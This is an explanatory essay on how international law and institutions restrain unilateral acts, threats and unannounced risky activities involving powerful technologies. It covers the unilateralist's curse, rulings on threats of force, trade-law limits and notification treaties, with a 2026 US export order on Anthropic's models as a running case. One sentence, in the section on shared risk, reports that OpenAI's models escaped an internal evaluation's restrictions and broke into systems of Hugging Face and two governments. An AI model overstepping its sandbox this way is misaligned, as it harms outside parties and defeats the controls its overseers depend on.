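# Limits on unilateral threats and mandated procedures in the international governance of powerful technologies

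## Why one actor's decision can become everyone's problem

The international governance of powerful technologies is the body of treaties, institutions and customs through which states try to limit the dangers of nuclear material, pathogens, toxic chemicals and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI). Much of it restrains states from acting alone. States promise not to threaten one another, to give notice of risky activities, to admit inspectors, to judge violations together, and to follow a set procedure when leaving an agreement. States have practiced this for decades in the nuclear and chemical fields, but most of these promises are still only proposals for AI.

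On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent a letter to Anthropic, an American AI company, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The requirement applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said it had no way to block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched both models off for everybody, according to a law firm's briefing, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The government was worried that military intelligence officers in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models, according to a Reuters report on the letter relayed by Kim (2026) in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*. Anthropic thought the evidence was weak. Its *Statement on the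 US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described a demonstration that had found a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. The company also objected to the recall of a product with hundreds of millions of users over such a narrow problem, as Aydoğan Ağlarcı (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*.

Whether the government or the company was right about the danger, a single department decided the matter for every user abroad. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that the European Commission was still working out the practical effects days later, and that its spokesman could only say that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners". Existing rules did little to restrain the department. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had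 told industry that remote access to cloud software is not an export, and Mayer Brown found no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on these legal grounds. The department imposed the controls by letter and ended them the same way. It exempted some trusted partners from the Mythos 5 restriction on 26 June and withdrew all the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

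The June order was a unilateral move, meaning a step that affects others' security or interests and that one state or firm takes without their agreement. A threat is a stated or signalled readiness to harm another party, usually unless that party does or stops doing something. The order would have been a threat if Washington had instead told European governments that it would cut them off unless they changed some policy. A mandated procedure is a step that a rule requires before, during or after an act, such as giving notice or admitting inspectors. Consulting those governments before acting would have been a mandated procedure if a treaty had required it.

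Developers train a model by running a vast number of arithmetic operations over data. The model's training compute is the total number of these operations, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training runs on AI chips, which are processors specialised for this kind of arithmetic, and produces a set of numbers called the model's weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Frontier models are the most capable ones at a given time. Barnett and Scher (2025) point out in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that training them takes many thousands of advanced chips, which for now probably makes the big projects visible to rival states and open to interference, though they add that this could change. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier AI.

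### Four kinds of unilateral move

Releasing a technology is often the hardest move to reverse, because a company that publishes an AI model's weights, for example, cannot recall the copies. Hackers like such open-weight models because they can run them on their own machines and alter the settings. Researchers at the security company CrowdStrike report that attackers used a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek against organisations in 14 countries (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*). Faced with the choice of whether to release, Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship model, while Z.AI published after running security reviews and warning organisations about weaknesses in their systems.

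An actor can also deny others a technology they have come to rely on, as the United States did in June. China's Ministry of Commerce has drafted an export ban on AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure or government networks, and the draft could also restrict "world-leading" language models abroad. Cutting off partners gives them a reason to become competitors, which the actor may not want. After the June order, European leaders united in calling for frontier models of their own, according to Semafor's *US’ Mythos restrictions heighten EU tech fears*.

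An actor can also attack someone else's programme with bombs, sabotage or computer intrusion. Israel's air force destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 on the ground that Iraq would use it to make a nuclear bomb. Attackers usually present such strikes as prevention, so the argument over whether they were justified depends on a forecast of what the target would have done.

Finally, a state can leave an agreement, as North Korea did when it announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. Leaving is often lawful and causes no immediate harm. But the remaining members lose the inspections and warning time that came with membership, which makes the other three moves easier for the departing state and more tempting for its neighbours.

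### Fear of the rival, and gain at others' expense

When a government or firm that understands the danger goes ahead anyway, it is often because it expects somebody else to. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lays out the reasoning of those who want their country to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. Two states, A and B, each either race or hold back. The numbers are payoffs, with A's listed first, and only their ranking matters.

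| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Suppose two actors, A and B, each choose whether to race or hold back. If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise without malice on either side.

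Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out this table to criticize it. They think it overstates the payoffs from racing, because racing adds so much risk of catastrophe, even for the winner. They doubt that the winner could dominate the loser. They also object to treating the rival's choice as fixed, since one state's racing makes the other's more likely. Suppose the added risk of catastrophe cuts the payoff from racing alone from 4 to 2.5. Racing is still the best reply to a rival that races, but holding back is now the best reply to a rival that holds back. Each side then faces an assurance problem, in which it would hold back if it were confident that the other was doing so. Inspections can supply that confidence. In the original table they would not be enough, because each side would want to race even if it knew for certain that the other had stopped, and only a penalty for racing would change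 its decision.

People also disagree about whether China is close enough behind the United States to make a unilateral slowdown risky. An essay called *America First* asks whether the United States could slow down by itself, on the ground that no other country can produce a frontier model. On this view, the United States needs to coordinate with China only if China might overtake it. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a Mozilla estimate from September 2026 that the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. A lead of that size might allow a short unilateral pause, but probably not a long one.

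Fear of falling behind can also lead to violence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that a government that believes AGI would let its rival dominate it has an incentive to go to war first, especially if the rival cannot credibly promise not to use the advantage.

A simpler motive is that the actor keeps the gain but shares the risk with others. Suppose an act is worth 10 to the firm that does it and has an expected harm of 100, spread evenly over twenty parties including the firm. The firm bears 5 of the harm and comes out 5 ahead, while the group as a whole is 90 worse off. Something similar happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's models got around the restrictions on an internal evaluation and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and to the Australian and Canadian governments, as Tom's Hardware recounts. OpenAI presumably ran the evaluation to learn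 what its models could do, but the governments had no say in the test and still had their systems broken into.

### Honest misjudgement: the unilateralist's curse

Harmful acts will still happen too often even if no actor is afraid or greedy and every actor wants only what is best for all. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In one of their examples, each of twenty nations can cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen judge it a bad idea, but one judges that the benefits outweigh the harms and cools the whole planet.

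In their model an act has a true value that nobody knows. Each actor forms an estimate, which is the true value plus a random error, and acts if the estimate comes out above zero. When the true value is negative, each actor has some probability p of making an error large enough to see the act as worthwhile. It refrains with probability 1 − p. If the errors are independent, all n actors refrain with probability (1 − p)^n, so the probability that at least one acts is

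P = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each actor has a 10% chance of going wrong (p = 0.1), the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%, for five actors. It is 65% for ten and 88% for the twenty nations in the sulphate example. The risk rises even though no one's judgement is worse, because there are more chances for someone to be badly wrong, and one such error is enough. Errors in the other direction don't cancel this out, since an actor who is far too pessimistic about a harmful act merely refrains, which is the right choice anyway.

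Auctions have the same structure. The winner tends to overpay because he is the bidder with the highest estimate. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) also starts from this parallel. Experienced bidders know this and bid lower, and an actor considering a drastic act can make the same correction by asking what the act is probably worth given that everyone else has considered it and declined. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high an estimate a careful actor should require before acting in one simple version of the model, where true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1. With two actors, each should require an estimate of at least 0.54, and with four, at least 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post, objects that people talk as though the curse applied to any group of agents, when it applies only to agents who take their own estimates at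 face value. Whether governments are such agents is an empirical question, but a government that has just convinced itself of something is not well placed to ask why nobody else agrees.

Sharing information makes errors much less likely. If the errors follow a normal distribution and five actors average their estimates before deciding, the group errs about 0.2% of the time in the worked example, down from 41%. A plain majority vote achieves most of this reduction, because three or more of the five must be wrong at once, which happens in 0.9% of cases. This is much of the argument for making actors consult. But consultation is not always possible. The actors may not know of one another, and the facts that would settle the question may themselves be the hazard, as with the recipe for a dangerous virus. Even people who have read the same briefing still disagree. States may also lie about what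 they know, a problem the model leaves out by design.

The formula also assumes that actors err independently, but real judgements are rarely independent. Governments read the same intelligence, and firms hire from the same few laboratories. If all actors shared one judgement, they would all err together, and P would stay at 10% however many there were. The table includes a middle case in which actors share one judgement half the time and judge independently otherwise.

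| How often a harmful act goes ahead (p = 0.1) | Independent | Half shared | Fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five actors, each free to act | 41% | 25% | 10% |
| Ten actors, each free to act | 65% | 38% | 10% |
| Five actors, majority vote | 0.9% | 5% | 10% |

When actors' errors are correlated, the unilateralist's curse is weaker, but collective decisions also do less to correct it. If five governments all rely on the same faulty report, their vote is no more reliable than one government's opinion. A procedure that brings in independent evidence, such as an inspector's own measurements, can therefore do more good than one that only adds more parties.

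Requiring everyone to agree creates the opposite problem. Bostrom and colleagues point out that when any single member can block an initiative, each additional member makes it more likely that someone will block a good one by mistake. If five states each hold a veto, and each has an independent 10% chance of mistaking a good proposal for a bad one, the proposal fails 41% of the time.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* rejects the worry about unilateral action, drawing on a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that history does not clearly show that more conformity would have been better. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, on the Vietnam War, when most colleagues with the same clearance would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successful mavericks are easier to remember than failed ones, and that past societies may have been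 so deferential that a bias towards acting alone did some good. The second answer seems fair for dissent and publication, but it is less convincing for large, permanent acts. In 1859, the landowner Thomas Austin released about two dozen European rabbits in Australia, reportedly expecting that they "could do little harm", and the country could not get rid of their descendants.

Motives can also be mixed. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realized that splitting uranium could cause an explosion of unprecedented power, and he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared a German bomb and confided in colleagues. According to Bostrom and colleagues, this set off Britain's atomic project. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. Which motive dominates still matters, because the remedies differ. Consultation can correct an honest mistake, but it does nothing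 to stop a firm that understands the risk and is content for others to bear it.

### Who can say no

A treaty binds only the states that have consented to it. Firms are not normally parties, so a treaty reaches them through the laws of the states where they operate. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the main inspecting body for nuclear material, checks states' accounts of what they hold. If a state breaks its obligations, the agency's governing board can report it to the United Nations Security Council, which can authorise force or order sanctions that bind every UN member. Either decision needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. Some vetoes may reflect honest disagreement about the common good, as in the model, but others plainly protect the state that casts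 them or its friends.

The UN Charter forbids the threat of force as well as its use, yet the states that agreed to this ban rely on other threats to make their agreements hold. Sanctions deter a breach only if governments believe they will follow, and announcing them in advance is a threat by any ordinary definition. Those harmed by a unilateral move also turn to threats. The Decoder reports that after the June order, Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute said Europe could not compete with models like Mythos and should secure its access by contract, backed by credible threats in trade policy. Some strategists would go further and let states hold back each other's AI projects by threatening to sabotage them, a situation Barnett and Scher rate as carrying a high risk of war.

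The threats an agreement relies on differ from the threats it forbids mostly in procedure, meaning who makes the threat, what finding must come first, and how the harm is limited. This distinction works reasonably well against weak states but badly against strong ones, because any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto sanctions against itself.

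## Legal bans on threats and coercion

Until 1945 a state could lawfully threaten another with war. In 1854 Japan signed a treaty with the United States after Commodore Matthew Perry said he would otherwise land with his men and stay until the matter was settled. The Hague Convention of 1907 on the opening of hostilities treated an ultimatum as one of the two proper ways to begin a war. The League of Nations, founded after the First World War, made any threat of war the concern of all its members and let any of them call a meeting about it, but its rules did not forbid such threats.

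Article 2(4) of the UN Charter requires members to refrain from "the threat or use of force" against another state's territory or independence. The two exceptions are self-defence against an armed attack and force authorised by the Security Council. The Charter defines neither "threat" nor "force", but states at its founding conference in 1945 rejected a Brazilian proposal to add economic measures, and most lawyers since then have taken "force" to mean military force.

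### Whether the act itself would be lawful

The International Court of Justice (1996), the UN's main court, said in an advisory opinion on nuclear weapons that a threat of force is unlawful if the force itself would be. To apply this test, a lawyer first works out what force the state is signalling and when it would use it, then checks whether that use would fit one of the two exceptions to the ban on force. A state may announce in advance a use of force that fits an exception, but announcing one that doesn't is a breach even if the state never carries it out.

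If a government threatens to bomb a neighbour's data centres unless the neighbour hands over an island, the threat is unlawful because the bombing would be. The government may lawfully say that it will shoot back if the neighbour invades, because that would be self-defence. The Court's examples of unlawful threats were threats of force to take territory, or to make another state follow or abandon a political or economic course.

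The judges then had to apply the test to nuclear deterrence, which depends on other states believing that the weapons might be used. Some governments argued that merely possessing nuclear weapons is an unlawful threat. The Court did not accept this as a general rule. It held that the answer depends on the use a state has in mind, and in particular on whether that use would necessarily be out of proportion to the attack it answered. The judges split seven to seven on the main question, and the president's casting vote decided that using nuclear weapons would generally break the laws of war. But the Court could not say whether it would do so when a state's survival was at stake. Nuclear states say they are preparing for that case, so the test did not settle whether nuclear deterrence is lawful.

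The test also requires people to be able to tell what a state is signalling, which is harder with a military build-up than with an ultimatum. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, Albania called the formation of British warships sailing past its coast threatening, but the Court found their passage lawful. When Russia massed troops near Ukraine in December 2021, it denied that it planned to invade and said that where it stationed forces on its own soil was its own business. China agreed, and other states did not contest the point. Russia invaded two months later. A government can therefore frighten a neighbour without breaking Article 2(4) by moving its army while staying silent or offering reassurances.

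### An order to an oil rig

International tribunals have rarely found that a state made an unlawful threat. The clearest case in which one did is *Guyana v. Suriname*, which an arbitral tribunal decided in 2007 under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Guyana had licensed a Canadian company, CGX, to look for oil in an area of seabed that both countries claimed. On 3 June 2000, Surinamese navy boats approached the company's rig at night and ordered it to leave within 12 hours. They said the crew would otherwise be responsible for the consequences, and the rig left.

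The Surinamese navy did not mention guns when it gave the order, and an officer later testified that he had no instructions to use force and would not have done so. But the people on the rig believed that he might, and the tribunal gave more weight to what the order conveyed than to what the navy intended. Suriname argued that it was only enforcing the law in its own waters. The tribunal accepted that police work at sea can involve some force, but it found this order closer to a threat of military action. Suriname also argued that the order was a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act that the law permits in response to another state's breach. The tribunal rejected this defence too, because countermeasures may not involve force.

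Guyana won the ruling but received no compensation. The tribunal also found Guyana at fault for preparing to drill in disputed waters without giving Suriname detailed official notice. Both countries had acted unilaterally, and earlier talks might have prevented both actions.

Some lawyers think the tribunal lacked jurisdiction to rule on the threat. States had given it power over disputes about the law of the sea, and Article 2(4) belongs to a different treaty. The tribunal relied on a provision that lets it apply other rules of international law, but according to a commentary at International Law Observer, this confuses the law a tribunal may apply with the kinds of case it may decide. The objection matters for enforcing Article 2(4) because no court has automatic power to hear complaints under it. Guyana could bring its claim only because the incident happened at sea, between two parties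 to a treaty with compulsory arbitration.

### Threats that keep the peace

The legal scholar Romana Sadurska argued in 1988 that the law should treat threats more leniently than force. Her view, as summarized in *Threat of force (public international law)*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, was that a threat is a lesser wrong than an attack and can be an "economical guarantee against open violence". She gave nuclear deterrence as one example. If a state backs down when threatened, nobody dies, whereas a state barred from making threats might have to choose between doing nothing and going to war. She also thought that some threats could help enforce the law where no institution could.

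Most states and the Court disagree and hold that the two bans have the same scope. The text supports them, since Article 2(4) covers "threat or use" in one phrase. The Court's test also considerably weakens Sadurska's best example. A state may already threaten to defend itself, so the law permits deterrence as long as the planned response would be lawful. Her argument makes a difference only where carrying out the threat would be illegal. In those cases, if the target defies the threat, the state that made it must either back down or break the law, and others stop believing a state that backs down too often. A right to make such threats would also be of little use to states with small armies.

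Still, she was right that a successful threat can be less bad than the alternatives. For example, a government might threaten to destroy a secret weapons plant, and the owner might then dismantle it. Under the Court's test, the threat is unlawful if the strike would have been, even though the plant is gone and no one was hurt. Many governments would privately welcome the result, which may be partly why they so often let other states' threats pass without a formal complaint.

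### Treaties signed under threat

The ban would achieve little if a state could use a threat to obtain a signature and then hold the other side to it. Under Article 52 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if a state procured it by threatening or using force in violation of the principles of the Charter. The whole treaty is void, including any clauses the victim might have accepted freely. The victim can still object after going along with the treaty for some years, whereas a state that signed because of a mistake or fraud could lose that right.

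The rule against treaties obtained by force covers only unlawful force. If a country repels an invasion and makes the invader sign a peace treaty, the treaty stands. A state that claims coercion also has to prove it. In the 1970s Iceland tried to escape a 1961 fisheries agreement with Britain by saying that it had signed while the Royal Navy was using force to oppose its fishing limits. The International Court of Justice agreed that a treaty concluded under a threat of force is void, but refused to act on a general accusation without evidence.

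At the Vienna conference, a group of mostly developing countries wanted Article 52 to cover economic and political pressure too. Western governments refused, fearing that states would use such a rule to escape any bargain they had struck from a weak position. As a compromise, the conference adopted a separate declaration that condemns economic coercion but does not make any treaty void. An agreement limiting a state's AI projects would therefore be void if the state signed because a rival threatened to bomb its data centres and the bombing would have been unlawful, but it would be binding if the rival had threatened to cut off the state's supply of chips.

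### How trade law treats a threat

World Trade Organization (WTO) members have gone further than the Charter in restraining economic threats, though only in trade. Before the WTO existed, a government that thought another was cheating could judge the matter itself and impose a penalty. The United States often did this under section 301 of its Trade Act of 1974, which required the US Trade Representative, the president's chief trade official, to investigate foreign practices, decide whether they violated American rights, and retaliate if they did.

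Article 23 of the WTO's rules on disputes requires members to follow set procedures at each stage of a dispute instead of acting alone. A member that wants redress for a breach of WTO rules must bring a case, and may not declare on its own that a breach has occurred. If it wins, it may not decide alone how long the loser should have to comply, and it may retaliate only after the members' dispute body has authorised the amount.

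Section 301 remained in force after the WTO began in 1995. The Trade Representative had to reach a decision within 18 months of starting an investigation, but a WTO case could take longer, so the statute allowed the United States to decide that another member had violated its WTO obligations before the WTO had ruled. The European Communities, the EU's trade arm at the time, brought a complaint against the law itself, so they did not need to show that the United States had abused this power in any particular case.

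The US argued that a law which merely permits a breach is not itself a breach. In its report of December 1999, *US – Section 301*, the panel rejected this argument with an analogy. Two farmers who have long quarrelled over trespass agree to give up force and always go to the police. One of them then puts up a sign on the boundary warning that trespassers may be shot on sight. Although he has not shot anyone and the sign does not say that he will, he has hardly kept his promise, and his neighbour will stay away from the boundary.

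The panel thought the threat did damage in two ways. It gave the United States leverage, since a government facing a possible penalty may give in to a demand that it would have defeated in a fair hearing. It also affected businesses. An importer choosing between a Belgian and a Canadian supplier will lean towards the Canadian if the United States might suddenly put a high tariff on Belgian goods. The Belgian firm loses the order even if the tariff never comes. The panel concluded that the statute's wording alone posed a serious threat and presumptively broke Article 23.

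The panel upheld the statute because of promises the United States had made. When the president sent the WTO agreements to Congress in 1994, he attached an official statement that the Trade Representative would base any finding of a WTO breach on the rulings of WTO panels. American lawyers repeated this commitment before the panel. The panel held that these promises had removed the threat, but that its approval would lapse if the United States withdrew them.

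This was a clever settlement, because the other members got the assurance they wanted without Congress having to amend the law. But it depended on future administrations honoring that assurance. In 2018 the United States used section 301 to impose tariffs on Chinese goods over the treatment of American technology, arguing largely that WTO rules did not cover China's practices. A WTO panel ruled against the tariffs in 2020. The United States kept them and appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which no longer had enough members to hear the case.

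### The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument

The EU responded by preparing a counter-threat and setting a four-step procedure for using it. Its Anti-Coercion Instrument, a 2023 law, covers cases in which a foreign government uses or threatens to use trade or investment to make the EU or a member state change a policy. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the law in 2021. The Independent's *What are EU anti-coercion instruments?* traces the proposal to complaints that China and the first Trump administration had used trade as a political tool.

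| Step | Who decides | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Examine the suspected coercion | Commission | Up to four months |
| Confirm that it is coercion | Member states, by qualified majority | Eight to ten weeks |
| Negotiate with the foreign government | Commission | No set limit |
| Adopt measures in response | Commission, subject to a vote of member states | Should take effect within three months |

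A qualified majority means at least 15 of the 27 member states, with at least 65% of the EU's population. Four states with more than 35% of the population can therefore block a finding. If every step took its full time, the EU would need about nine months, not counting the negotiations. The Independent estimates that the whole process would take between a few months and a year.

Besides imposing tariffs, the EU can restrict imports and exports, exclude foreign bidders from public contracts worth some 2 trillion euros a year, limit investment, and weaken intellectual property protection. It can also restrict services, which would hurt the United States more than a tariff on goods because American firms such as Amazon, Microsoft and Netflix sell so many services in Europe.

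A clear case arose in January 2026, when President Trump threatened extra tariffs on eight European countries until they let the United States buy Greenland. France called for the EU to use its Anti-Coercion Instrument, which it had never used before, and governments also prepared tariffs on 93 billion euros' worth of American goods. Trump dropped the threat within days, after talks with the head of NATO, so the Commission never had to ask for a vote on using the instrument. The instrument may have helped to deter him, but so may the prepared tariffs, the financial markets or the talks.

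The EU had apparently still not used its anti-coercion tool by November 2026, when Global Trade Policy Observatory's *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion* said political hesitation was blocking it at the second step. Governments have to vote to recognise that coercion is taking place, knowing that the foreign power is watching how they vote. The paper proposes that the Commission make this finding alone, while member states keep control of the response. Zurstrassen and Schaupp (2026), in *Europe needs new trade tools*, likewise think the EU already has the tool it needs against coercion but lacks the political will to use it.

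The proposal would make it quicker to name a coercer and would probably spare small states some pressure, but the same governments would still hesitate when they had to vote on the penalty. A finding of coercion starts a public quarrel with a major power, and the current vote keeps the EU from starting one just because a few officials have misread a trade dispute. But the vote also slows the procedure, so a foreign government that only wants to win a concession in the next few weeks has little to fear from it.

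### What states may still do

Outside these arrangements, most economic pressure is lawful. In the 1980s the United States stopped its aid to Nicaragua, cut imports of Nicaraguan sugar by 90% and then imposed a full trade embargo. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1986 that none of this broke the general rule against intervening in another state's affairs, but that the embargo broke a treaty of friendship and commerce between the two countries. A state that wants protection from economic pressure therefore needs a specific promise from the state that might apply it.

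Trade agreements contain many such promises, but they also make exceptions for national security. Under Article XXI of the WTO's main agreement on goods, a member may take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, in circumstances that include war or another "emergency in international relations". The United States has long maintained that each member judges for itself whether the exception applies. A WTO panel disagreed in 2019, in a case between Ukraine and Russia. It held that panels can review whether an emergency exists, but it left governments wide freedom in how to respond. When other panels applied similar reasoning to American steel tariffs in 2022, the United States rejected the rulings and said it would not change the tariffs because of them.

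Export controls fall within this gap, and the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, shows how little procedure a government may need to impose them. The Commerce Department used national-security export controls, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune*. Its regulations treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, which helps explain how the order could reach Anthropic's own foreign staff. The regulations also let the department tell a single company by letter that it needs a licence for a particular export, and the department appears to have relied on that power.

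The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted Anthropic's complaint that it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The department did not have to publish a draft or hold a hearing, and Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual court review. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports that the ban made no exception for allies' nationals. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially stop the release of new frontier models, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*.

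A foreign government that wanted to challenge the order would have struggled to find a rule that it broke. No one had threatened force. Article 23 did not apply because the order did not punish a breach of trade rules. The WTO's agreement on services mainly protects foreign companies that want to sell in a country's market, and it does little for foreign customers when their supplier's own government cuts them off. The EU's instrument did not apply either, because the US government had not asked Europe to change any policy. The instrument could also have been too slow, since the Commission may take four months just to examine a case and the department lifted the last controls after 18 days.

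The United States and China have used export controls on chips and rare earths against each other more openly. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. China complained to the WTO that December, and the United States replied that the WTO had no authority to judge national security matters. The United States has since voluntarily relaxed some of the restrictions. In January 2026, the Commerce Department began reviewing proposed sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful but no longer leading chip, case by case instead of with a presumption of refusal.

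Rare earths are a group of metals used in magnets, motors and chipmaking equipment, and China refines most of the world's supply. Trade law once worked well against China's limits on exporting them. The United States, the EU and Japan challenged its export quotas in 2012 and won in 2014, and China abolished the quotas the next year. China had defended the quotas as a way to conserve a natural resource, an argument WTO judges are used to testing. When it introduced new controls in April 2025, requiring export licences for seven of the metals, it cited national security. In October 2025 it announced far wider rules, which would have covered goods made abroad with tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths and required case-by-case review of exports for advanced chips and for AI with possible military uses.

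Trump responded by threatening an additional 100% tariff. Within three weeks the two governments agreed to a truce. China suspended the October rules until 10 November 2026 but kept the April licences, and the United States suspended for a year a rule that extended its export blacklist to companies majority-owned by firms already on it. Neither side went to a tribunal or conceded that it had acted unlawfully. Other countries whose factories depended on the metals were not included in the talks. Because both sides had only suspended their measures, each could threaten to bring them back when the year ended.

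## Duties to notify and consult other states

A state that refuses to limit its actions may still agree to tell other states what it plans to do. A notification is a message that a rule requires one party to send to others about a planned act or an accident. No treaty required the United States to warn European governments before its June 2026 order on Anthropic's models, but states have accepted duties to notify others about missile tests, nuclear accidents, epidemics and genetically modified organisms.

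The launch agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in Moscow on 31 May 1988 sets one of the simplest of these rules. Its text appears in the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*. At least 24 hours before either side launches an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, it must tell the other the planned date, the launch area and the area where the warheads should land. For a submarine launch, it need only name the sea, or the quarter of the ocean, from which it will fire. The notice goes through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow. It stays valid for four days, and the sender need not report a cancellation, or a postponement within that time.

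### Six choices in a duty to notify

Anyone drafting such a rule has to decide what triggers the duty, who must notify whom and by when, what the message must contain, and what the recipient may do in response. The table compares the 1988 agreement with three other sets of rules. The Early Notification Convention of 1986 covers nuclear accidents. The International Health Regulations, revised in 2005 and administered by the World Health Organization (WHO), cover disease outbreaks and other health emergencies. The Cartagena Protocol of 2000 covers trade in living modified organisms, such as genetically engineered seed.

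| | Missile launches | Nuclear accidents | Health emergencies | Modified organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Any planned launch of a long-range or submarine-launched ballistic missile | A release that could affect safety in another state | An event that may be an international emergency | First shipment of an organism for release into the environment |
| Sender | Launching state | State responsible for the facility or activity | State where the event occurs | Exporting state, or the exporter |
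| Recipient | The other party | States that may be affected, and the IAEA | WHO | Importing state's authority |
| Deadline | At least 24 hours before | "Forthwith" | Within 24 hours of assessing the event | Before the shipment |
| Content | Date, launch area, impact area | Time, place and nature of the accident, then data on the release | Cases, laboratory results, source of the risk | The organism, its intended use, a risk assessment |
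| What the recipient may do | Hold consultations, if both sides agree | Ask for more information and consultations | Seek verification, offer help, inform other states | Acknowledge in 90 days, then approve or refuse within 270 |

The trigger for a duty to notify causes the most trouble, because the state that would have to give notice usually decides whether an event meets it. A missile launch is easy to define, and the other side's radars will probably detect it anyway. An accident that "could" matter abroad is much harder to define. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to a probable source in the southern Urals, but Russia denied responsibility and no state sent a notice. The doses were too low to harm people in other countries, so a government could have argued that it had no duty to notify anyone even if the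 cloud came from its territory.

The health regulations give governments less discretion. They must notify WHO of an outbreak if officials judge that it meets at least two of four criteria: its impact is serious, it is unusual, it might spread abroad, or it might lead to restrictions on travel or trade. They must always report a few diseases, including smallpox and SARS. The AI incident channel that the United States and China agreed to in September 2026 has no comparable criteria yet, because the two countries have no shared definition of an incident (The Tribune, *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, 2026).

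A precise trigger for notification can also miss dangerous cases. India and Pakistan agreed in 2005 to announce ballistic missile tests but left out cruise missiles. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile, which flew more than 100 km into Pakistani airspace before crashing. India did not use its hotlines to Pakistan and acknowledged the accident 48 hours later. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026), a study of launch notices, reports that some Pakistani leaders still believe India fired the missile on purpose.

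Who must be notified matters most when a government fails to give notice. A state that hears nothing from its neighbour can only complain, but WHO can ask the government to confirm press reports or tips and expect an initial reply within 24 hours. If the government refuses to cooperate, WHO may share what it knows with other states.

More detailed notifications are more useful to the recipient, including its intelligence services. According to Alberque and colleagues, China may have avoided a launch notification agreement with the United States partly because advance notice would help American intelligence prepare its sensors. The 1988 US-Soviet agreement does not require the sender to name the type of missile.

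### Notice, consultation and consent

A state fulfills a duty to notify once the other state has the information. A duty to consult also requires it to listen to objections and negotiate in good faith before it acts, although it may go ahead if the talks fail. Only a duty to obtain consent lets the other state stop the action.

In the 1950s France planned to divert water from Lake Lanoux, in the Pyrenees, to generate electricity, and to return the same amount to the river before it reached Spain. Spain said France needed its agreement. An arbitral tribunal ruled in 1957 that France had to take Spain's interests into account but did not need its permission, because requiring permission would have given Spain a veto over what France did on its own territory.

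The Cartagena Protocol requires the importing state's consent. That state has 90 days to acknowledge the notice and 270 days from receiving it to approve the shipment, attach conditions, refuse, or ask for more time or information. Silence does not count as consent, and the importing state may refuse as a precaution when the science is uncertain. But the procedure does not cover modified grain that will be eaten, fed to animals or processed, which makes up most of the trade. The United States, Canada and Argentina, all large exporters of modified crops, have not joined.

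States accepted a veto over imports of these organisms largely because the organisms end up on the importer's own territory, where the importer could have banned them anyway. Training an AI model at home is more like the French power scheme than a shipment of seed, so governments will probably agree to consult each other about it long before they agree to ask permission.

### What a missed notice cost Uruguay

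The River Uruguay forms part of the border between Argentina and Uruguay. Under a 1975 treaty, a country planning works that might affect the river must first tell a joint commission, which has 30 days to judge whether the works could seriously harm the other country. If they could, the planning country must notify its neighbour, which has 180 days to respond. If the neighbour objects, the two have another 180 days to negotiate, and if they fail to agree, either may go to the International Court of Justice. Together, these periods can delay a project by about 13 months.

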